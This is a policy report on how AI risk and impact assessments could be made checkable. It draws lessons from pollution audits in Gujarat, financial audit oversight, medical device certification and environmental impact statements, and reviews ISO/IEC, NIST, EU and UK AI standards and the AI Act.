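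Even if xAI and OpenAI could measure expected damage perfectly, they would still disagree about how much is too much, because xAI's limit is $1 billion and OpenAI's is hundreds of billions.

Developers also benefit from flexible terms, which let them keep releasing models when results are awkward. Vague wording doesn't prove that they chose it for this reason, because a company may not know where to set a limit. A better test is whether developers make promises that need no new science. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised to let outside evaluators report without interference, and technical difficulty can't explain that omission.

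This may be changing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators who would have the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks the right to redact concedes too much.

Auditing firms may prefer standards that require more auditing, just as developers may prefer loose ones. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure, and auditing protocols came seventh in importance. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and security tests. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the paper's recommendations and that independent reviewers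 looked for bias.

Self-interest is only a partial explanation, because people without an obvious stake also disagree about methods, and developers share some interest in agreement. Song and colleagues suggest that even competitors could benefit from sharing well-defined risk thresholds. Technical problems largely explain why nobody has agreed on tests and limits for the most capable models, but they explain much less about why companies publish so little or control what reviewers may say.

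### Standardise now or wait?

People who favour waiting to set standards argue that early ones preserve immature methods. If a law had required METR's original task set in 2025, it would now require a test that can barely tell the best models apart. Detailed rules also encourage box-ticking, and the DNA laboratories could comply with a standard and still miss its purpose. Pouget and Zuhdi report that some standards organisations advised the EU against using its usual product safety approach if it wanted both legal certainty and requirements that depend on "subjective testing".

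Their opponents reply that waiting leaves each developer to define its own duty. The methods may never mature, because every new generation of models brings new abilities to test. Early rules can also produce the evidence needed to improve them, as New York's did. Song and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for safeguards, in which acting early may be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence may make it too late to act.

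A middle position is to set rules now for what developers must report and who may assess them, while leaving test methods open to revision. For the model with a 10% success rate, a reporting rule could require the developer to state the version tested, the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and how long testers spent on it. Readers could then see that the model failed a 20% threshold after three attempts, even if the developer preferred to report the result for a single attempt. The rule would still work if the tests later changed completely.

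Rules on assessors could start with the terms of their contracts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October 2026, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published the study for which it had much greater access and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A standard could require every assessor to have that right, whatever tests they use. Requirements for competence would be harder to write, since strict ones could leave almost nobody qualified and loose ones would admit the firms that damaged the reputation of New York's audits.

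A standard that leaves methods open could also let developers switch tests whenever a result is inconvenient. In its January update, METR re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks and published the old and new results side by side, so readers could see how much of the change came from the test. A standard could address the problem by requiring the same comparison whenever a method changes and naming a body to decide when methods should change.

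Like New York's law, the middle position still leaves open how much risk is too much. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission work with civil society to set thresholds, and give the example of a hiring system whose scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups. Crossing that threshold would lead to further investigation rather than an automatic ban. This is a sensible use of imprecise measurements, because an error would lead to an unnecessary investigation rather than the loss of a product.

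## What made assessment claims checkable in other industries?

Factories, listed companies and makers of medical devices have often chosen and paid the auditors who assess them. A company that dislikes a strict auditor can look for a lenient one, a practice called auditor shopping. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a conflict of interest. Several industries have changed their rules to deal with this, and researchers tested one of these changes in a field experiment.

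### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although the written rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report.

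*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while independent re-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

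The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
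- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A 20% chance of a re-check deters more than it may seem to. If an auditor invents ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one gets checked is:

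1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

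The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and concentrated in the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants less than 50% over a limit faced a closure warning or disconnection from power in under 10% of cases, while those more than ten times over faced one in over 70%. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a penalty. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

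The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that step separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could accept higher pay and keep inventing readings if nobody checked, and with re-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the re-checks might start colluding with the auditors.

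Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the researchers' own network, reports that software now picks the auditor so that neither auditors nor officials can. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also call for random assignment and forbid auditors to check their own earlier work. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause lets a project's owner assign an audit. The rules don't explain how that clause fits with random assignment. Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may lack the staff to act on an accurate report.

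### Company accounts

Financial audits rely on two sets of rules. Accounting rules cover what a company reports and how, such as when to count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards set out how the auditor checks that report and how much evidence to collect. For AI, the equivalent of accounting rules would define the harms and how to measure them, and auditing standards for AI would set out what an assessor has to do before signing.

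The United States had rules for both companies and auditors when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems across many industries, describes a widespread view that Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. The rules had not been enough because nobody outside the profession was inspecting the auditors. They had regulated themselves for more than 50 years, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*.

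Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them. Inspectors examine the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years, and the board must publish the results. It withholds criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In September 2026, the board published withheld parts of two reports because the firms had missed that deadline (PCAOB, 2026). The board can also revoke a firm's registration, which ends its right to audit public companies. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes the board's largest mass revocation.

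Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act requires only the partner in charge to change. Even so, oversight seems to have helped. Raji and colleagues cite one study which found that inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. They cite another which found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. Investors also reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after oversight began, a sign that they found the figures more credible.

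Inspectors still find many poor audits. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The Big Four are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
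| EY alone | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they examine because those audits look risky, so the deficiency rates for all audits are probably lower. A deficient audit also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. Audits of brokerage firms are worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

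George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, questions the Big Four's improvement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Extending the earlier trend would have given a deficiency rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the drop from 20% to 8% at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't see whether the board removed any.

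Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives a Big Four rate of 12% for 2020, so low rates have occurred before. But readers can't tell from the 2025 reports whether audits got better or inspections got gentler. An overseer needs independence and open records as much as the auditors it inspects do.

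### A valid certificate for fraudulent implants

In the European Union, makers of high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company that the maker chooses and pays. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison.

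TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, which gave staff time to hide the industrial silicone, and it never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. The certificate was genuine, but PIP largely did not follow the quality system it covered. Comparing PIP's silicone purchases with its sales would probably have exposed the fraud.

The rules at the time allowed unannounced visits but did not generally require them. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. A French appeal court nevertheless found one notified body, TÜV Rheinland, negligent in 2021.

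The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made several of these options mandatory. It required notified bodies to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. Lead auditors could generally lead audits of the same manufacturer for no more than three years. National authorities and experts from the European Commission would jointly assess the notified bodies. To discourage auditor shopping, the regulation required manufacturers to disclose whether another notified body had already refused the same device.

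The manufacturer still chose and paid the notified body. In 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies to certify them in time under the stricter system.

### Environmental impact statements

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must publish a detailed statement before it builds or approves a project that would significantly affect the environment. The agency that wants the project is responsible for the statement, which creates a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues quote a former Indian environment minister on the same flaw in India's system: "The person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report."

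The American system made it hard for an agency to omit an issue unnoticed. Under regulations issued in 1978, an agency began with "scoping", in which it asked the public and other agencies which issues the statement should cover. It then published a draft, invited comments and responded to them in the final version. If residents commented that a planned road would drain a wetland and the agency ignored them, they could sue, and a judge could send the statement back. The agency could not claim that nobody had raised the problem, because the residents' comment would be on record. Applicants have no such chance to point out that Developer A's one-page checklist omits them.

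The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones. An agency can still build a road after predicting serious damage and explaining it fully.

Critics of environmental impact statements complain about delay and paperwork. According to the White House Council on Environmental Quality, statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. The threat of a lawsuit encourages agencies to include everything, which makes the important parts harder to find. In 2023, Congress set a general limit of 150 pages and two years. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on what a statement should cover, in a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah whose statement ran to more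 than 3,600 pages. The Trump administration also withdrew the 1978 regulations. These changes should make statements faster to write, but they also make omissions harder to challenge.

### What the systems have in common

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. Nearly all had specific standards, and every one gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever companies chose and paid their auditors, the auditors needed accreditation. The table applies similar headings to the four cases.

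| | Gujarat's experiment | US company accounts | EU devices after PIP | US impact statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Numerical pollution limits | Accounting rules and auditing standards | Safety requirements and the approved design | Issues chosen in scoping; no limit on harm |
| Access | Site visits and samples | The company's records | Surprise visits and tests of devices | A published draft |
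| Independence | Random assignment and a central fund | Company chooses and pays; limits on other services | Manufacturer chooses and pays; lead auditors rotate | Agency assesses its own project |
| Oversight of assessors | Random re-checks | PCAOB inspections | National authorities and EU experts | Public comments and courts |
| Consequences | Penalties for plants; lower pay for inaccurate auditors | Fines and loss of registration | Loss of the certificate | A court can send the statement back |

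Clear criteria are not enough if assessors apply them differently. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more consistent.

The evidence on independence is stronger. Car owners who can choose their own emissions inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Regular rotation might reduce this leniency, but it also loses the knowledge of the business that an auditor gains by staying, and studies disagree about whether compulsory rotation helps.

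Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse, since auditors in other industries routinely see confidential material. The PIP case illustrates that a right of access achieves little if the assessor has no duty to use it. Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them, and they support an oversight board for the profession. They acknowledge that their survey of the evidence is selective. Some features may work only in combination, and the Gujarat experiment, which provides the best evidence on these questions, tested several together.

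### Where AI differs

AI products change much faster than factories or breast implants. A re-check in Gujarat could take place ten days after the audit because the plant was still running the same equipment, but an AI developer might have updated its model by then. However, a developer can store an exact copy of a model and its settings. If the rules required developers to keep every assessed version, a second assessor could repeat the test months later under nearly identical conditions, which no pollution inspector can do because smoke disperses. The second assessor might learn little about the version then on sale, so the rules would also have to specify which updates require a new assessment.

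Many AI harms have no settled measure, which makes assessments of them harder to check. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings was evidence of a bad audit. Impact ratios for hiring tools can be checked in nearly the same way. A city could re-calculate a random fifth of its bias audits from the original records and penalise auditors whose figures were wrong. For a risk such as loss of control, a re-check could show whether the assessor ran a test properly, but not whether the test measures the danger.

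There are also few past losses to learn from. Insolvent companies and ruptured implants eventually reveal which assessments were wrong, and assessors can adjust their methods. The most severe AI risks offer no such record. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year, and the true figure is 5%. The chance of ten years without one is:

- 0.99¹⁰ = 90% if the assessor is right
- 0.95¹⁰ = 60% if the true risk is five times higher

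A decade without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the assessor was right. Hiring tools, by contrast, make thousands of decisions a year, so their assessors could compare predictions with outcomes within months.

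## What have technical standards bodies produced?

In Gujarat, auditors compared their readings with a pollution limit that the government had set. AI assessors have few such limits, so they often turn to technical standards bodies. Most of these are private organisations in which experts from companies, governments and universities agree on a text. Since 2023, standards bodies have published guidance on assessing AI risks and impacts, a standard for certifying organisations that make or use AI, and a European standard with legal effect. None of these texts sets a limit on how unfair or dangerous an AI system may be.

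### Who writes a standard

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the UK. Their experts meet in committees, which draft a text, circulate it for comments and revise it. For AI, a subcommittee called SC 42 does this work. The members then vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Suppose 30 participating members vote:

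- In favour: 22 ÷ 30 = 73%, which is enough
- Against: 8 ÷ 30 = 27%, which is too many

Eight national bodies can therefore stop a draft that 22 support. This power keeps out requirements that many countries consider unworkable, but it also gives drafters a reason to turn disputed requirements into recommendations.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that the committee had 143 members. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, a summary of that report, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society.

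The European Commission considers the number of civil society experts exceptionally high for a standards committee, according to the European Ombudsman's letter of September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The number can still be low, because standards committees usually attract few such people. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A company that pays an engineer to attend every meeting probably gets more of its wording into the standard than a charity whose volunteer attends a few.

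### Guidance on impact assessment

The international standard that bears most directly on assessment claims is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42005. Its free preview includes the table of contents, which shows what an organisation should document:

- the system, its purpose, and its intended and unintended uses
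- the data and their quality
- the algorithms and models
- the places and languages in which people will use the system
- the people it affects, directly or otherwise
- its benefits and harms, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse
- measures to address those benefits and harms

Developer A's checklist covers very little of this, while Developer B could fill in most of the headings from its test. An employer comparing the two documents in this format would see the difference within minutes.

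ISO/IEC's final draft of January 2025 has more detail on timing. An organisation should decide in advance when to assess its systems, and should consider a new assessment if a system's use, data, performance or legal setting changes, among other things. The new assessment should come before the change takes effect. If Developer B retrained its tool on another employer's hiring records, it should therefore consider the consequences before selling the new version.

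However, the draft leaves most of the difficult decisions to the organisation. The process can vary with the organisation's "risk appetite", meaning how much risk it is willing to take. An organisation can also reserve assessments for "high-risk" systems, provided it documents what it means by that. Developer A could define a high-risk tool as one that rejects applicants with no human involved. Its own tool only ranks applicants, so Developer A could skip the full assessment and still say that it followed the guidance. Outsiders should receive documentation of the process "where appropriate", but the organisation decides when that is.

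Almost every sentence of advice in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 contains "should" or "can", and the published version is also guidance, so it sets no requirements that a developer could fail to meet. The standard would be more useful to readers if developers published their completed assessments, because readers could then judge the contents themselves.

### A certificate for the company

ISO/IEC 42005 is one of several related texts, which differ mainly in whom they address and whether anyone can fail them.

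| Text | What it covers | Who can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | How to assess a system's impact on people and society | Nobody; it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | How to manage AI risks | Nobody; it is guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system of an organisation that makes or uses AI | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifiers that check organisations against 42001 | The certifier |

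ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. It requires the organisation to assess AI risks, consider the consequences for individuals and society, audit itself and correct problems. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on assessing the risks, and ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing the consequences. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules for certifiers, such as what their auditors must know and how much time an audit needs.

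Suppose the maker of the applicant-ranking tool has twelve products and holds a 42001 certificate for "the development of recruitment software". An employer considering the tool could draw these conclusions:

| The employer's question | What the certificate shows |
|---|---|
| Does the maker have a procedure for assessing AI risks? | Yes |
| Does the maker follow it? | Yes, in the cases the certifier examined |
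| Did the certifier examine the ranking tool? | Not stated |
| What impact ratio does the maker consider acceptable? | Not stated; the maker chooses its own criteria |
| Does version 3.2 treat disabled applicants fairly? | Not stated |

Certifiers usually check a sample of an organisation's work. If the certifier looked closely at three of the twelve products, chosen at random, it would have a 25% chance of including the ranking tool. Even a close look might not help applicants, because the maker sets its own minimum impact ratio. If the tool fell below that minimum, managers could accept the remaining risk, record their decision and keep the certificate.

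The certificate is still worth more than Developer A's claim. To earn one, Developer A would need more than the checklist. It would have to write down its criteria, consider applicants as well as itself, and show an outsider that it followed its own procedures. How much more the certificate is worth depends on how often certifiers turn careless companies away, and certifiers rely on fees from the companies they check. ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements for certifiers but does not stop companies from choosing and paying them.

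Buyers may expect too much of these documents. ISO sells 42001 and 42005 together as "your essential toolkit for ethical, compliant, and trustworthy AI." An organisation could use both conscientiously and still sell a tool that disadvantages disabled applicants, if it decided the disparity was acceptable.

### The US framework

The best-known American text is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions. For the ranking tool, "map" would include working out whom the tool affects, "measure" would include calculating impact ratios, and "manage" would mean deciding what to do about the results. "Govern" covers who is responsible for the work.

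The framework is voluntary, has no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so Developers A and B could both describe their work as aligned with it. NIST still listed the framework on its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), after updating the page on 30 September 2026, along with a concept note for a version adapted to critical infrastructure. The page's new title follows an instruction from President Trump to federal agencies, which Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, describes as an attempt to fix what the president considers a branding problem.

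Even voluntary guidance involves political choices about which harms to include. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. If NIST does so, a developer could consider fewer harms and still truthfully say it follows the framework.

NIST also houses the government's centre for AI testing and standards. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The 2025 reorganisation made it the industry's main government contact for testing and tasked it with developing guidelines and voluntary standards. It can therefore influence how developers test their models, but its guidelines are not legally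 binding.

### European standards with legal effect

A harmonised standard is harder for a company to ignore. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission, in its reply of February 2026 to the Ombudsman's inquiry, explains how this works:

1. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of the European standards organisations.
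2. The organisations draft it. Commission officials observe and advise, but don't write the text.
3. The Commission checks that the result covers the law's requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities presume it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. If a law required "adequate" testing and a harmonised standard specified 1,000 test cases, a company that ran all 1,000 would have a strong answer to a regulator who thought it should have run more. Companies can comply in other ways, but must then show that their method is good enough. The Ombudsman's letter points out that in practice the standard can be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

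The first such standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems is EN 18286:2026. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The maker of the ranking tool could use EN 18286 to show that it has the procedures the EU's AI Act requires, but the presumption would not cover the Act's separate requirements on matters such as data and accuracy.

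A separate draft standard, prEN 18228, covers risk management. It can support a presumption of conformity only after CEN and CENELEC finish it, the Commission accepts it, and the Official Journal publishes its reference. Until then, a company can follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that it identified the right risks.

### Why the European programme ran late

The Commission's first request for AI standards set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The reference to EN 18286 appeared almost 18 months after that deadline and more than five years after JTC 21 began work.

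Part of the delay arose because the committee was drafting detailed rules while legislators were still changing the AI Act. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the adopted law. The subject was also unusually broad. According to the Ombudsman's letter, drafters had to make choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The committee also could not simply adopt ISO's existing texts, because they let an organisation fit its assessment to its own appetite for risk, and a harmonised standard has to protect other people from the risks that organisation is willing to take.

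Quality control also took time. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act. The Commission says such early checks help avoid late rejections, which were common when it relied on outside consultants. That seems a reasonable use of time, since a rejected standard gives nobody a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC eventually took steps to speed up. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two decisions by their technical board to support the committee's work on harmonised standards. Measures announced in October 2025 let a draft that passes the public enquiry vote be published without the usual final vote, and assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. These shortcuts save months, but they weaken the main argument for using a standards body, which is that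 everyone with a stake has had a chance to object.

### Britain's plan to start with best practice

In September 2026, the prime minister committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 12 October, describes how the institute intends to contribute. AISI would start by working with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and it does not seek to mandate requirements.

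AISI is starting now because AI has outpaced several practices that developers use to manage risk. Some risks now arise during development, before a model has any customers, so a standard that covered only finished products would miss them.

The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, which gives it experience that few standards committees can match. It also belongs to an international network of public AI institutes, with ten members including the United States, the EU and Japan. The network completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the members agreed on how to report a test, a later standard could start from a method that several governments already used.

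The plan is weak because developers can decline to take part. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI therefore has a reason not to propose practices that the leading developers would refuse. Its best practice could still make assessment claims easier to check if it specified, for example, that developers should state how many attempts each test allowed. A general recommendation to "test thoroughly" would give developers another document to cite but give readers no more information.

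### Are technical bodies the right place for this?

Standards bodies have advantages that a new regulator would take years to build. Companies have already argued over the text, so they are less likely to reject it as impractical. An ISO standard can apply in many countries, so the maker of the ranking tool doesn't have to prepare a different assessment for each market. Certifiers and accreditation bodies already exist, and many check companies' information security against a similar ISO standard. New York had none of this when its bias audits began, and its auditors could not agree on which group to use as the comparison.

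One practical objection is that ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 39 pages of ISO/IEC 42005. That is a trivial cost for a large employer, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to pay it to find out what a company's claim means. The free preview stops before the recommendations. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. ISO guidance that the EU has not harmonised does not have that status.

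The slowness of standard-setting is harder to fix, because it comes from building the consensus that makes companies accept a standard. Standards bodies can reduce the harm from delay by starting with rules on reporting, which should outlast any particular test.

The most serious objection is that technical experts end up making value judgements. An engineer can explain how to calculate an impact ratio and its uncertainty, but has no special authority to decide whether 0.8 is fair enough. CEN and CENELEC hesitated to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights. If legislators leave the limit to the standards bodies, and the standards bodies leave it to each company, the company decides how much harm it may do. A harmonised standard that required only "an appropriate, documented threshold" could make matters worse, because a company that chose 0.6 would have the same legal presumption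 as one that chose 0.9.

A better division would leave methods to technical bodies and limits to legislators or regulators, who answer to the public. But the two are hard to separate completely. A seemingly technical detail, such as the definition of "shortlisted", can determine whether a tool meets the limit. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask who argued for which definition.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

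Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who draft AI standards, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committees' minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025.

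The European Commission had already defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), where it called transparency a key principle for standards organisations and noted that their code of conduct is mandatory for all participants. But it said the committee could not share its minutes with the public because of copyright and data protection. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work in detail and checking the final standards, but argued that it had no power to interfere with technical content that met the law's requirements. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and the standards organisations had to report every six months on how they had involved smaller companies and civil society.

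This shows that the Commission supervises the drafting more closely than critics might assume, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see who takes part. Data protection is a reason to withhold individuals' names, but a list of organisations and the number of experts each sent would reveal little or nothing personal. The argument for keeping minutes private is better, because participants may compromise more readily if nobody can quote them. A committee could meet that concern by publishing a summary of the options it considered and its reasons for choosing one, without attributing remarks to anyone.

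In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the process and tries to make it inclusive. Questions about agendas, minutes and lists of participants remained unresolved. The Court's 2024 ruling covered finished standards but did not settle whether the public interest also requires disclosure of documents from the drafting stage. On 27 November 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that develop these standards.

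By then the Commission had proposed replacing the EU's general law on standardisation from 2012. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists changes including new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and a greater role for common specifications, which the Commission can write itself. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) adds that the proposals should make standards faster to produce and give smaller companies more representation. These aims can conflict, since smaller companies and charities need time to read drafts and respond. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, so the experts drafting the current AI standards may finish before any new rules on openness apply to them.

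## What does European law require an assessment to contain?

The EU's AI Act creates three assessment duties for high-risk AI systems, which include software for sorting CVs, according to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*. Makers must manage their systems' risks (Article 9) and show that the systems meet the Act's requirements (Article 43). Some organisations that use these systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). An amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. Rules for the largest general-purpose models already apply, and a voluntary code explains how to follow them.

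### Managing risk under Article 9

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows what Article 9 requires. Throughout the life of a high-risk system, its maker must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- estimate those risks, both in the intended use and in foreseeable misuse
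- evaluate any further risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale
- adopt measures to deal with them, starting with changes to the design

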